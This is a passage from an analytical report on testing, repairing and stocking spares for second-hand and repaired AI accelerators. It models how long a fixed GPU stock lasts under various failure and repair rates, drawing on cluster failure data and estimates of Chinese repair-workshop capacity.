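The last stage is to run a job across several machines. Liu and colleagues found that two servers are enough to reveal most communication faults, and one to two hours is enough for persistent slowdowns. During training, they replace a server at the next checkpoint if it slows the job by about 10%, and immediately if it slows the job by 20% or more. RDP's *Acceptance Testing an AI GPU Cluster* recommends a longer final test, running a real training job for 12 to 48 hours. The Shenzhen firm with the 256-server test room has space for such tests, but a small workshop may have to leave them to the customer.

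At Amazon, adding an improved version of the one- and two-server tests raised the average time between failures from 9.2 to 16.7 hours. Amazon's testing system still missed 7.8% of bad servers and flagged 12.4% of good ones.

### How long to test

A fault that comes and goes may not appear during a short test. If it appears at random, once every T hours on average, a test lasting t hours has this chance of catching it:

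1 − e^(−t/T)

The table gives the result for a fault that appears once a week.

| Length of test | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% |
| 24 hours | 13% |
| 48 hours | 25% |
| 1 week | 63% |
| 3 weeks | 95% |

Few workshops can keep a module on the bench for three weeks, but its owner can give it a trial period before returning it to regular work. Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues describe a similar practice in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*. Titan's operators moved GPUs that had uncorrectable memory errors to a separate group of spare machines for stress tests, and returned those that failed there to the vendor.

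Monitoring during probation may give some warning of a failure. In a ByteDance cluster, GPU and memory temperatures often changed in the eight hours before certain faults, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). But Lablup examined 751 measurements before ten GPU failures and found none that was a consistent warning sign.

### A year with 128 second-hand GPUs

The closest public evidence on running old accelerators without the manufacturer's support comes from DumpsterCluster, which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built from 128 used V100s. They ran language models on it for a year. The GPUs cost about $200 each in 2024, and the whole cluster cost about $32,000, including second-hand processors, motherboards and network cards.

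The team stress-tested the GPUs first and removed unsuitable ones. It also installed 10% more GPUs than it needed, within the 5 to 20% surplus that Cui and colleagues estimated a large cluster would require. Its account of the screening gives no rejection rate, so a buyer can't tell how many used V100s it takes to get 128 good ones.

Over the year, the cluster had 58 incidents, or about one every six days.

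| What fixed the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|
| PCIe reset | 32 |
| Reset after a software problem | 18 |
| New central processor | 5 |
| New network card | 2 |
| New GPU | 1 |

Only eight incidents, or 13.8%, required a replacement part. Cao and colleagues divide those eight by 128 GPUs to get an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, but only one of the eight parts was a GPU. The GPU replacement rate was therefore 0.8%, but with only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. Central processors failed much more often. If both sockets in each of the 16 servers were filled, five of 32 failed, or 16%.

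"Recoverable" is too reassuring a label for the 32 PCIe resets. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, counts a failure as recoverable only if the job can resume without a hardware reset. By that definition, at most 18 of DumpsterCluster's 58 incidents (31%) would qualify. A worn connector or weak solder joint can also cause PCIe errors that a reset clears only temporarily. The published breakdown doesn't show whether the resets were spread across the cluster or came from a few GPUs.

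These GPUs were used but had not been repaired. Most had probably worked for years without a serious failure, whereas every repaired unit has failed at least once, and a reballed one has also been heated several extra times. The replacement rate for repaired V100s would probably be higher than 0.8%. The rate for H100s could also differ, because they have more memory and draw more power.

### Matching repaired units to work

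A GPU that may fail again is a poor choice for a large training job, which can stop if any of its GPUs fails. According to Lablup, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. That is roughly one interruption per 2,100 GPU-days. At the same rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would stop about every two days.

Now suppose that 51 of the 1,024 are repaired GPUs that each fail once every 100 days. The expected number of interruptions a day is

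973 ÷ 2,100 + 51 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.97

so replacing 5% of the GPUs with repaired ones has doubled the interruptions. If those 51 GPUs each answered users' requests separately, and every failure took a day to fix, they would lose about 1% of their time without stopping any others.

DumpsterCluster shows how an owner can limit the effect of a GPU failure when a model needs more than one GPU. An 8-billion-parameter model ran on groups of four V100s, so a dead GPU stops only one of the 32 groups. Using small groups doesn't reduce total output, since the reported speed of all 128 GPUs is exactly 32 times that of one group. A 70-billion-parameter model ran on groups of 16, so one failure would remove an eighth of the capacity. The software needs only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, which even a module with a badly slowed NVLink might provide.

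An accelerator failure is more disruptive in deployments that serve the largest models, because a single request may depend on many accelerators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) describes a recovery system for such deployments.

The next table is a judgment based on these risks, and it assumes that each unit has passed the full test sequence.

| Repair or history | Suitable work |
|---|---|
| New fan or thermal paste | Any |
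| New power stage or connector | Serving first, then training after several weeks without a fault |
| Reballed package | Serving in small groups |
| Many remapped memory rows | Short jobs that are easy to repeat |
| Any unexplained wrong answer | None until someone finds the cause |

GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets were on average more than 10 °F (about 6 °C) hotter than those at the bottom, and they lost contact with their computers more often. This is a reason to put repaired modules in the coolest places. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests running servers that keep losing GPUs at lower clock speeds and giving them shorter, less important jobs.

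### Evidence on repeat failures

No workshop seems to have published what share of its repaired accelerators fail again. The best evidence that a solder repair can last comes from the Titan supercomputer. In 2013 its GPUs often lost contact with their host computers, until technicians soldered the cards to fix the problem. Tiwari and colleagues report that these errors were almost negligible after the repair, and their records run to February 2015, more than a year later.

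The boards still failed later because of the corroded resistors. Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework in all, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The solder repair was also easier to get right than most workshop repairs, because thousands of cards had the same known defect and none had high-bandwidth memory.

Records from ordinary servers suggest that most repairs last. Wang, Zhang and Xu, in *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?*, analyzed 290,000 repair tickets from 2012 to 2016 and found that over 85% of fixed components never had the same failure again. But about 82% of the failures were in hard disks, so this is weak evidence about accelerators.

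A few machines fail repeatedly. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Meta calls such servers "lemon nodes". Over a long period of observation, it identified 40 that its health checks and repairs had not dealt with, and the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Amazon uses a simpler rule and replaces any server that needs attention three times in a week.

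In Microsoft's figures, the average time to a server's next incident fell from 719 hours after the first incident to 152 hours after the twentieth. Servers may get worse with each repair, but much of the drop could be because only failure-prone servers reach a twentieth incident.

### What a 90-day warranty tells a buyer

Ensei's 90-day guarantee suggests that the company can afford to redo the repairs that fail in that time, but many could still fail. If a workshop charges $5,000 for a repair and a second attempt costs it $1,000, a 30% failure rate adds an average of only $300 to its cost per repair.

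Some faults take longer than 90 days to return. One server in *When GPUs Fail Quietly* lost GPUs in March 2025, June 2025 and January 2026, with about seven months between the last two losses.

Even a good 90-day record can mean poor survival over several years. The table assumes that repaired units keep failing at a constant rate.

| Still working after 90 days | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
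| 98% | 92% | 78% |
| 90% | 65% | 28% |
| 80% | 40% | 7% |

This is too pessimistic if bad repairs fail early and the rest last, and too optimistic if the new joints wear out.

To find out whether repaired accelerators fail more often than those that have never been repaired, a workshop would have to follow every repaired unit by serial number for at least a year, recording the original fault, the repair, the hours of use and every later failure. It would also have to count the units it couldn't fix and follow never-repaired units of the same model and age doing the same work. About 200 units in each group would usually be enough to tell a 10% annual failure rate from a 20% one. The larger Shenzhen firm could enroll that many repaired units in a month if it really handles close to 500.

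Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published Titan's GPU failure records, which include GPU positions that failed several times. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes those records but uses only the time to each GPU's first failure, so researchers could still study the later failures.

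## Parts, tools and skills needed at a site cut off from supply

An isolated site that runs out of power stages can't order more, as a Shenzhen workshop can. It has only what it stored beforehand, what it takes from dead units and what it can make. Some supplies keep for decades, but others spoil within a year.

### The bench

Most of the tools are ordinary electronics equipment: multimeters, a bench power supply with an adjustable current limit, a thermal camera, microscopes, soldering irons, hot-air tools, a preheater and an oven for drying boards. The specialized items are an X-ray machine, a rework machine big enough for an accelerator's package, and servers for testing modules.

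Manufacturers sell rework machines for packages larger than the H100's. Kurtz Ersa's *Powerful systems for manual soldering and rework* describes one for AI chips that measure 150 by 150 millimetres, weigh up to 500 grams and have more than 20,000 solder joints. Its heating head supplies up to 4,800 watts. A separate unit removes old solder without touching the board, which avoids the damage copper braid can do.

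The site also needs spare parts for its repair equipment, because heating elements, temperature sensors and X-ray tubes wear out. It needs a separate reballing stencil for each pattern of solder balls. Two rework machines of the same model are safer than one of a better model, because each can supply parts for the other.

Test servers wear out too. If technicians repair 50 modules a year and plug each one in three times, that adds up to 150 insertions in the test sockets. The sockets' lifespan is uncertain because NVIDIA's rating of 200 insertions doesn't apply to them. A sensible site would spread the work over all eight sockets and use its most worn baseboard for the first, riskiest tests.

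### Consumables and how long they keep

The storage times below are rules of thumb from ordinary electronics practice. Brands differ, and many products still work after their expiry date.

| Item | Typical storage life | How to stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain solder wire and bars | Decades | Clean off the oxide |
| Solder balls | One to two years, sealed | Store in dry nitrogen |
| Solder paste | About six months, refrigerated | Use balls, wire and separate flux instead |
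| Liquid or gel flux | One to two years | Dissolve solid rosin in alcohol when needed |
| Thermal paste and pads | A few years | Keep sealed and cool, and remove heat sinks less often |
| Water-glycol coolant | A few years | Test it regularly and renew the corrosion inhibitor |
| Rubber seals and hoses | Five to fifteen years | Store in the dark, away from heat |
| Chips in sealed dry bags | A year or more | Bake before soldering |

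Ten reballs a year at 3,000 balls each would use 30,000 balls, which weigh about 25 grams if each is 0.6 millimetres across. A site could easily stock a century's supply, but the balls would oxidize long before anyone used them. It should therefore store solder as bars and learn to make balls, or at least to clean old ones.

Coolant is bulkier. A closed loop uses almost none in normal operation, but one leak can empty it, so a site needs enough in reserve to refill at least one loop.

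### Drawings, software and people

Leaked circuit diagrams exist for the 40-gigabyte A100 card, but a site with other modules can't count on finding any. It can make a partial substitute by photographing both sides of a healthy board, recording the resistance and voltage of every power rail, and noting the markings on every chip. Technicians can then strip one dead board and trace its wiring. This work is much harder once the last healthy module of that type has failed.

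Official manuals are easier to get, but they cover only replacing whole parts. Dell's *How to replace the GPU Base board on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) is a public 3D guide that goes through the fans, tray, covers and heat sinks in order. It is a web page, so the repair site has to save a copy before losing its internet connection.

Makers are also publishing more of their designs. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has given the rack and compute-tray designs for its new Vera Rubin generation to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center hardware designs. These could help a machine shop make a bracket or a cooling connection, but they probably won't help anyone trace a fault on the module's own board.

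The site also needs offline copies of drivers, diagnostic programs and the firmware for every board revision. Someone should test installing all of it on a disconnected machine, because some programs may need to contact a license server to run.

Skills are harder to keep in reserve than parts. If 5% of 1,000 modules fail each year and each takes a technician two days to repair, the work takes 100 days, less than half of one person's working year. A site would still want at least three trained people, because one might leave or fall ill. If a fifth of the repairs involve reballing, those three would share ten reballs a year, too few to stay good at it. They could practice on packages with dead memory stacks, which have little other use.

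### How many spares to hold

Suppose 1,000 modules each contain one part of a certain type, and 2% of these parts fail each year. If technicians replace each part as it fails, the site should expect

1,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 100

failures in five years. A site with exactly 100 spares would have only a 53% chance of getting through the five years, because the actual number of failures varies.

If the failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here that is √100 = 10. To be 95% sure of having enough, the site adds 1.645 standard deviations:

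100 + 1.645 × 10 ≈ 117

Larger sites need proportionally fewer spares, because random variation matters less in a large group.

| Modules | Expected failures in five years | Spares for 95% confidence | Spares as a share of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 117 | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,052 | 10.5% |

The 95% chance applies to only one type of part. If the modules depend on 20 types with the same failure rate, and the stock of each has a 95% chance of lasting, the chance that none runs out is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Raising this overall chance to 95% takes about 129 spares of each type. Twelve more power stages cost very little, so a site should overstock cheap parts and accept more risk only on expensive ones.

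A bigger problem is that nobody knows the failure rate in advance. A site that counts 20 failures in its first year might have a true annual rate anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, or 60 to 155 failures in five years, a range far wider than the allowance for chance.

Ageing increases the number of spares needed. If the failure rate starts at 2% a year and rises by one percentage point each year, there will be 200 failures in five years, and the 117 spares will run out about halfway through the fourth year. Records from the first years would show little of this increase, because most of the extra failures come later.

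Shared defects are the largest source of error in this calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a manufacturing fault destroys the same part in 300 of the 1,000 modules. The chance that 117 spares will last then drops from about 96% to 86%, and raising it to 95% takes about 400 spares. Titan's corroded resistors show that this risk is realistic. Spares from the same production batch may have the same fault, so a site should buy from several batches and, where it can, from several makers.

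### What a plan for orbital data centers adds

Data centers in orbit would face a similar problem, because every spare has to arrive by rocket. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) works out what it would take to maintain one. The design divides one megawatt for computing, enough to run roughly 800 H100s and their servers, among 200 replaceable 5-kilowatt cartridges.

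Turyshev calculates how many spares to stock with the same kind of Poisson formula, but for a six-month wait between deliveries. If 12% of cartridges fail each year, 21 spares give 99% confidence of having enough. Turyshev also recommends holding an additional full set of parts for each foreseeable event that could disable many units at once, such as a bad production batch, contaminated coolant or faulty firmware that overstresses the hardware.

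The next table applies Turyshev's failure rates to five years without deliveries. The rates are design assumptions for equipment in orbit, unsupported by flight data, so the comparison between parts is more useful than the exact numbers.

| Part | Number installed | Assumed failures a year | Spares for five years at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cartridge | 200 | 12% | 138 |
| Major robot unit | 12 | 10% | 10 |
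| Network switch unit | 40 | 8% | 23 |
| Pump | 40 | 4% | 13 |
| Storage module | 700 | 3% | 122 |
| Optical or electrical transceiver | 400 | 2.5% | 62 |
| Power converter | 160 | 1.5% | 18 |
| Valve or thermal controller | 300 | 0.6% | 14 |

A cartridge holds several accelerators, so 12% a year equals perhaps 2 to 3% for each one. Without deliveries, the site would have to store more than two-thirds as many cartridges as it runs. Repairing the accelerators inside failed cartridges would reduce that stock, which is the main reason for an isolated owner to do board-level repair.

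Turyshev also gives a condition for when refurbishing a failed unit beats replacing it. Refurbishment wins if

repair kit + robot labor + testing < recovered fraction × (cost of building a new unit + cost of launching it) + risk term

The recovered fraction is the share of a new unit's value that the refurbished one provides. The risk term is described as "the reliability premium for a refurbished item." If that means the expected cost of extra failures, it should be added to the costs on the left, because its current position would make a less reliable repair look more attractive.

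Turyshev concludes that the condition favors reusing cold plates, enclosures, robot frames and the magnetic parts of power supplies before attempting semiconductor-level repair. These parts are heavy, so reusing one saves a large launch cost, and often only a cheap seal, bearing or connector has failed. They also stay useful longer than chips do. Turyshev's plan keeps the frames and cold plates wherever possible but replaces the compute cartridges with newer ones every four years, so it makes little sense to spend many hours repairing a chip that is due for replacement.

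An isolated site on the ground should value these parts differently. It pays no launch costs, and a decent machine shop can make an enclosure or even a simple cold plate, but the site can't make an accelerator's package and won't receive a newer one. The right-hand side of the condition must therefore include all the computing the site would lose, which can justify long and uncertain work on the electronics. Reusing the cold plates still makes sense because it is easy.

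The orbital workload also suggests that labor would be a minor constraint. Random failures require about 70 repairs a year per megawatt, which take 87 to 172 robot-hours in total. Scheduled upgrades add another 323 to 349 jobs, but an isolated site would skip nearly all of them because it would have nothing newer to install. However, the robot-hours cover only swapping units, not soldering inside them.

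Turyshev favors sending failed units back to Earth early in a program, even at a loss, because a single failure may reveal a defect in the whole fleet. An isolated site should examine its first few failed units thoroughly before taking parts from them. It should also record each spare's batch number, test results and firmware version, since Turyshev doesn't count a spare with an unknown configuration as available.

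### Data centers designed to run without repair

Another approach is to give up on repair and seal the building. Microsoft tried this in 2018, when it sank a cylinder of servers off the Orkney islands in Scotland. The cylinder held 12 racks in an atmosphere of nitrogen, and nobody could go in to fix anything. The sea cooled the racks through plumbing that Fortune (2020) compared to the heat exchangers on submarines.

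Microsoft raised the cylinder two years later. Eight of its 864 servers had failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that this was one-eighth the failure rate of a comparison group on land. If both rates stayed constant for five years, a sealed site with 1,000 servers would lose about 23 of them, and an ordinary site of the same size would lose about 175. Because only eight servers failed, the true underwater rate could plausibly be half or double the measured one.

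Microsoft suspected that most of the difference came from using nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and from having no people around to bump the components. The trial changed both at once, along with the temperature, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The servers in Microsoft's cylinder dated from before the A100. In a sealed hall of accelerators, one failure would make a whole server unusable for jobs that need all of its GPUs, a problem the cylinder largely avoided. If 2% of accelerators fail each year, about 90% still work after five years, but only 45% of eight-GPU servers still have all eight. With no one to move working modules between servers, those jobs would lose more than half of their hardware.

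A site with technicians can still use some of the sealed design's methods, such as filtering sulfur and moisture out of its air, storing spares in nitrogen and opening servers only for a good reason. Clean air might have prevented much of the corrosion on Titan.

### How much still needs human hands

Software already handles much of the diagnosis in the largest data centers. Google's HardwareDx, for example, prescribes the next repair step, but technicians carry it out. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a robotics paper, describes human intervention as common for installing, routing and replacing data-center cables.

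Meta has the broadest publicly known trials of robots for this work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation, reports that two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been practicing cable swaps in Iowa since June 2025. ABB machines reseat components in Ohio, and a Kinova arm switches servers off and on. The Watney robots are slower than people and work under supervision. One Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

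In the laboratory, Microsoft's robots removed and replaced every connector on a GB200 GPU switch, according to the company's *CRAFT*. Another of its laboratory robots uses a tool modeled on chopsticks to separate overlapping cables so that a second arm can reach the port behind them.

Robots can also learn to insert a GPU. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote and improved the control software for eight two-armed robot stations, and one of the tasks was seating a GPU in a motherboard. People set safety limits, recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and checked the automatic scoring. The agents then ran experiments without help. They reached a 99% success rate on several delicate tasks, such as cutting a zip tie. *ENPIRE* reports only a "high" success rate for the GPU task.

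The team counted a trial as successful if the robot managed the task within eight retries. If nine independent attempts together give 99% success, a single attempt works only about 40% of the time. The robots' attempts weren't independent, so the true figure could differ. The success rate of a single attempt matters for repair because a failed attempt on an SXM module could bend its connector pins. The robots limit their grip force, so a misaligned push should stall before it breaks anything. Insertion is also only one step in replacing an SXM module.

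Newer racks may suit robots better because their makers are removing the awkward steps. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a server rack without cables, designed to let robots swap faulty servers, Robotics & Automation News reported. NVIDIA's latest rack design has cooling connections that join when a tray slides into place. In the factory, NVIDIA and its manufacturing partner Foxconn already use specialized robots for key steps in assembling GB300 racks, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026). But factory robots work on new, identical parts. Lenovo still reserves many servicing jobs for trained technicians, including replacing an NVLink switch tray or a power shelf (*Hardware replacement procedures*) and the water loop inside a compute tray (*Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)*).

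Machines can automate part of the soldering by heating a package, lifting it off and placing another. One manufacturer claims a placement accuracy of 0.01 millimetres for its machine (*ECU rework station*, 2025), but a technician still collects and reballs the removed chip. A reseller on NewPages advertises "one-click rework" for a machine that needs aligning only once for a batch of identical boards. That would suit a fleet with a shared defect better than one with many different faults.

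Robots that repair varied electronics are at an earlier stage. Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed system for industrial controllers, described in *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair*. It finds and removes screws, opens covers and releases plastic clips, and is designed to mill out damaged screw heads. The team suggests it could be used to replace a bad capacitor but reports no demonstration of this, and had not yet measured success rates. The system also needs a computer model of each device, which an isolated site would have to make for its own modules.

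As of late 2026, people still do most of the physical work, especially finding faults on a board, running repair wires and dealing with unexpected damage. Even in orbit, where keeping people alive is extremely expensive, Turyshev's cost estimates favor occasional human visits for sites of tens of megawatts and permanent staff starting somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a gigawatt. One reason is the number of repairs robots would leave unfinished. At 400 jobs a year per megawatt, robots that complete 99% of them would leave four per megawatt, or 4,000 a year at a gigawatt.

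Robots also break, so they require spares and someone to install them. At Turyshev's assumed failure rate, a site with 12 major robot units would need ten spare units for five years.

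## How long repair can keep a fixed stock running

If no new accelerators arrive, the number an owner has can only fall. How quickly it falls depends on how often accelerators develop lasting faults and how many of the faulty ones technicians return to service.

### A simple model

Let λ be the yearly failure rate and r the return-to-service rate. If λ is 9% and r is 0.5, a stock of 1,000 accelerators has about 90 failures in the first year and gets 45 of them back, for a net loss of 45. The next year's losses come out of a slightly smaller stock, and so on. After t years, the share still working is

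e^(−λ(1 − r)t)

With λ at 9%, 64% of the stock still works after five years without any repair. Repairing half the failures raises that to 80%, and repairing four-fifths raises it to 91%.

The same formula gives the time until half the stock has gone, which is 0.69 ÷ (λ(1 − r)). At a 9% failure rate, that is a little under 8 years without repair, 15 years if half the repairs succeed and 39 years if four-fifths do. The last figure isn't believable, because the formula uses the same failure rate for a 39-year-old accelerator as for a new one.

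The model also assumes that repairs are instant, which introduces little error if workshops are quick. At a 9% annual failure rate and a month per repair, less than 1% of the stock is out for repair at any time.

### Lasting failures and failures that a restart clears

The 9% rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Tom's Hardware calculated it from 148 interruptions caused by GPU faults and 72 caused by memory faults, over 54 days on 16,384 H100s:

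(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

But these were interruptions to a training job. Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the 9% is a poor measure of how many cards die, because most memory errors need only a spare row and a restart. Zeoli calculates that operators of the Delta supercomputer replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year.

GPU errors on Delta were far more common than dead GPUs. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors on 848 A100 and A40 GPUs over 855 days. In roughly the same period, operators replaced four of the 448 A100s.

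Other clusters also recover from many failures without replacing anything. *Leto* cites figures showing that operators cleared 22.7% of training failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs, by restarting on the same hardware. The rest needed at least a reset, but a GPU that needs a reset isn't necessarily dead. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks on a cluster with 783 B200s and 135 other Blackwell GPUs, and reports that failures requiring a GPU reset were rare.

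Operators can mistake temporary faults for permanent ones. Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, ran from 2013 with more than 4,200 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, the model that Titan used. At first its maintenance crew replaced every central processor that seemed to fail. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* (Bode, King and colleagues) reports that later tests found nothing wrong with most of the removed processors, so in 2017 the crew began trying a reboot before replacing anything. Only 140 of 1,525 processor faults turned out to be real failures. Nearly a third of the GPU failures required a new GPU, and a reboot fixed the rest.

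The table lists several yearly rates, most of them converted from published counts. The third column includes both replacements and milder events.

| GPUs | What the rate counts | Rate per GPU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's K20Xs, early years | GPU failures | 0.3% |
| Blue Waters' K20Xs, over eight years | Replacements | 0.4% |
| Delta's A100s | Replacements | 0.4% |
| Delta's H100s | Replacements | 0.8% |
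| DumpsterCluster's second-hand V100s | Replacements | 0.8% |
| About 32,000 GPUs at Meta | Interruptions from GPU computing and memory | 3% |
| Llama 3's H100s | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9% |
| A Korean cluster of 504 B200s | GPU errors | 13% |
| Titan's K20Xs at the worst point | Nodes lost | 23% |

The 3% is based on *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Problems with GPU computing and memory caused just under a third of these interruptions. The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server.

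The 13% is based on ten errors in 55 days. According to Lablup, NVIDIA prescribes restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server for each of them. The cluster could therefore have had all ten errors without losing a GPU.

A well-run data center probably loses less than 1% of its accelerators a year while they are fairly new. The evidence is thin because the Delta rates are based on six replaced cards and may exclude weak GPUs that the operators removed during testing.

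Some reports suggest much higher rates. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, many of which the vendor had to repair. If that rate applies to eight-GPU servers, it equals 3 to 7.5% a year for each GPU, including faults in other parts of the server. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware is lost each year, based on Titan, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Titan had a defective resistor, so the assumption suits a fleet with a shared defect better than an ordinary one.

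There are also anecdotes on the other side. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, though it may well have replaced GPUs inside those servers. Goedecke also found a forum comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or at most 3.7% a year.

### Three corrections

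The failure rate can change with age, and early records may not show that it will. Titan's GPUs failed at about 0.3% a year at first. Zimmer and colleagues later estimated that the 9,188 old GPUs still in the machine after the replacements were failing at five a day, or 20% a year. If a stock spent two and a half years at each rate without repair, 60% of it would remain after five years, whereas an owner who extrapolated from the early years would have expected 99%.

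Ageing doesn't always cause so many failures. Most of Blue Waters' K20Xs came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's, yet its operators replaced only 123 in eight years. Monthly GPU failures rose noticeably as the machine aged but stayed nearly flat from 2018 to 2021. Bode and colleagues attribute the increase to age because failures didn't drop when the GPUs became less busy in 2020. Differences in air and cooling could plausibly explain why Titan fared worse, since sulfur and heat drove its failures.

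Repaired units may also fail more often than the rest. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, one server lost a GPU twice within about a month. If a tenth of repaired units fail within 90 days and failures continue at that pace, their yearly failure rate is 43%. If the original units still fail at 9% a year and half of all repairs succeed, 74% of the stock works after five years instead of 80%.

A package may also survive only one repair, especially if that repair involves reballing. If four-fifths of first repairs succeed and each unit can be repaired only once, 87% of the stock works after five years, compared with 91% without that limit. After ten years the gap widens to 70% against 84%, because more units have failed twice.

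The third correction is for faults inside the package. These limit the return-to-service rate, r, because nobody has shown that they can replace a memory stack or a die in a used H100. If 40% of lasting faults are inside the package and a workshop fixes 80% of the others, r is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Moving a working package from a ruined board to a good one can save some units, but it doesn't help when the package itself has failed. At a 9% annual failure rate, even a workshop that fixed every fault outside the package would have 84% of the stock left after five years and 70% after ten.

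The 40% is a guess within a wide range. On Delta, two of the six replaced GPUs had memory faults. The other four wouldn't start, which could be due to a fault in either the board or the package. The package could therefore account for anywhere from a third to all of the six failures, and the sample is very small. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, memory caused 22.9% of interruptions, GPU computing 7.4%, and devices on the PCIe connection, some of which were GPUs, 18%. Spare rows can fix many memory errors, so memory's share of lasting faults may be smaller than its share of interruptions. In the Korean cluster, five of the ten GPU errors involved NVLink and two involved memory.

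The next table shows how each correction changes the share of accelerators working after five years. The columns give the repair success rate for faults a workshop can reach. The starting failure rate is 9%.

| Assumption | No repair | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 64% | 80% | 91% |
| Failure rate rises by three points each year, to 21% | 47% | 69% | 86% |
| Repaired units fail at 43% a year | 64% | 74% | 87% |
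| 40% of faults are inside the package | 64% | 73% | 79% |
| All three | 47% | 56% | 63% |

With all three corrections, a workshop that fixes 80% of the faults it can reach keeps 63% of the stock working, about the same share as the simple model predicts without repair. Repair still adds 16 percentage points, compared with 27 in the simple model.

### Which input matters most

The failure rate matters most, because the evidence for it varies so widely. The table returns to the simple model.

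| Yearly failure rate | 5 years, no repair | 5 years, half repaired | 10 years, no repair | 10 years, half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 9% | 64% | 80% | 41% | 64% |
| 20% | 37% | 61% | 14% | 37% |

At an annual failure rate of 0.5%, repair hardly matters for the first ten years, and a small reserve of spare modules would do nearly as well. At 20%, even a good workshop can't keep most of the stock running for long. Repair helps most at rates between these two.

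Measured failure rates range from 0.3% to more than 20%, a factor of about seventy. Raising the return-to-service rate from 0.2 to 0.8 would take a large improvement in skill but cut losses only fourfold. In this model, halving the failure rate reduces losses as much as going from no repair to fixing half of all failures. An owner with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend on cool, clean air before buying a second rework machine.

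The failure rate late in life is the hardest number to get, and Delta's H100 records cover only 146 days, which is too short to estimate it. Zeoli notes that Oak Ridge ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at more than 80% utilization, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error. That is encouraging for the memory in older GPUs, but the figure doesn't include dead boards or other faults.

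### Could China's workshops keep up?

The model assumes that somebody attempts every repair. According to industry sources in the Reuters article that BNN Bloomberg reprinted, an NVIDIA GPU generally needs repair after two to five years. The number of GPUs a workshop can serve is its yearly repairs multiplied by the years between repairs.

| Workshops | Repairs a year | GPUs served if each needs repair every 2 years | GPUs served if each needs repair every 5 years |
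|---|---|---|---|
| The two Shenzhen firms, at 700 a month together | 8,400 | about 17,000 | 42,000 |
| Twelve firms at 200 a month each | 28,800 | about 58,000 | 144,000 |
| Twelve firms at 500 a month each | 72,000 | 144,000 | 360,000 |

These are upper bounds because they use the two firms' maximum figures and, in the lower rows, assume the other ten firms are of similar size. They also count all attempted repairs, including failures, so if half the attempts fail, the stock keeps shrinking even with no repair queue.

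Published estimates of how many restricted GPUs China has are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That excludes chips smuggled in other years and the A100s that were imported legally. If 140,000 GPUs each needed a repair every two to five years, that would mean 28,000 to 70,000 repairs a year. The two Shenzhen firms could do at most 12 to 30% of them, while twelve firms of similar size could do roughly all of them.

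The repair interval of two to five years may be wrong. It implies that 20 to 50% of GPUs need repair each year, dozens of times Delta's replacement rate. At Delta's H100 rate, 140,000 GPUs would have only about 1,150 lasting failures a year, fewer than the larger Shenzhen firm alone claims to repair.

Several explanations could reconcile the two. The stock in China may be much larger than 140,000, or GPUs may fail more often there because of heavy use, poor cooling or rough handling during import. Much of the workshops' business may also be minor work that Delta's operators wouldn't count as a replacement. The sources' estimate may also be too short. All of these could be true at once, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which are.

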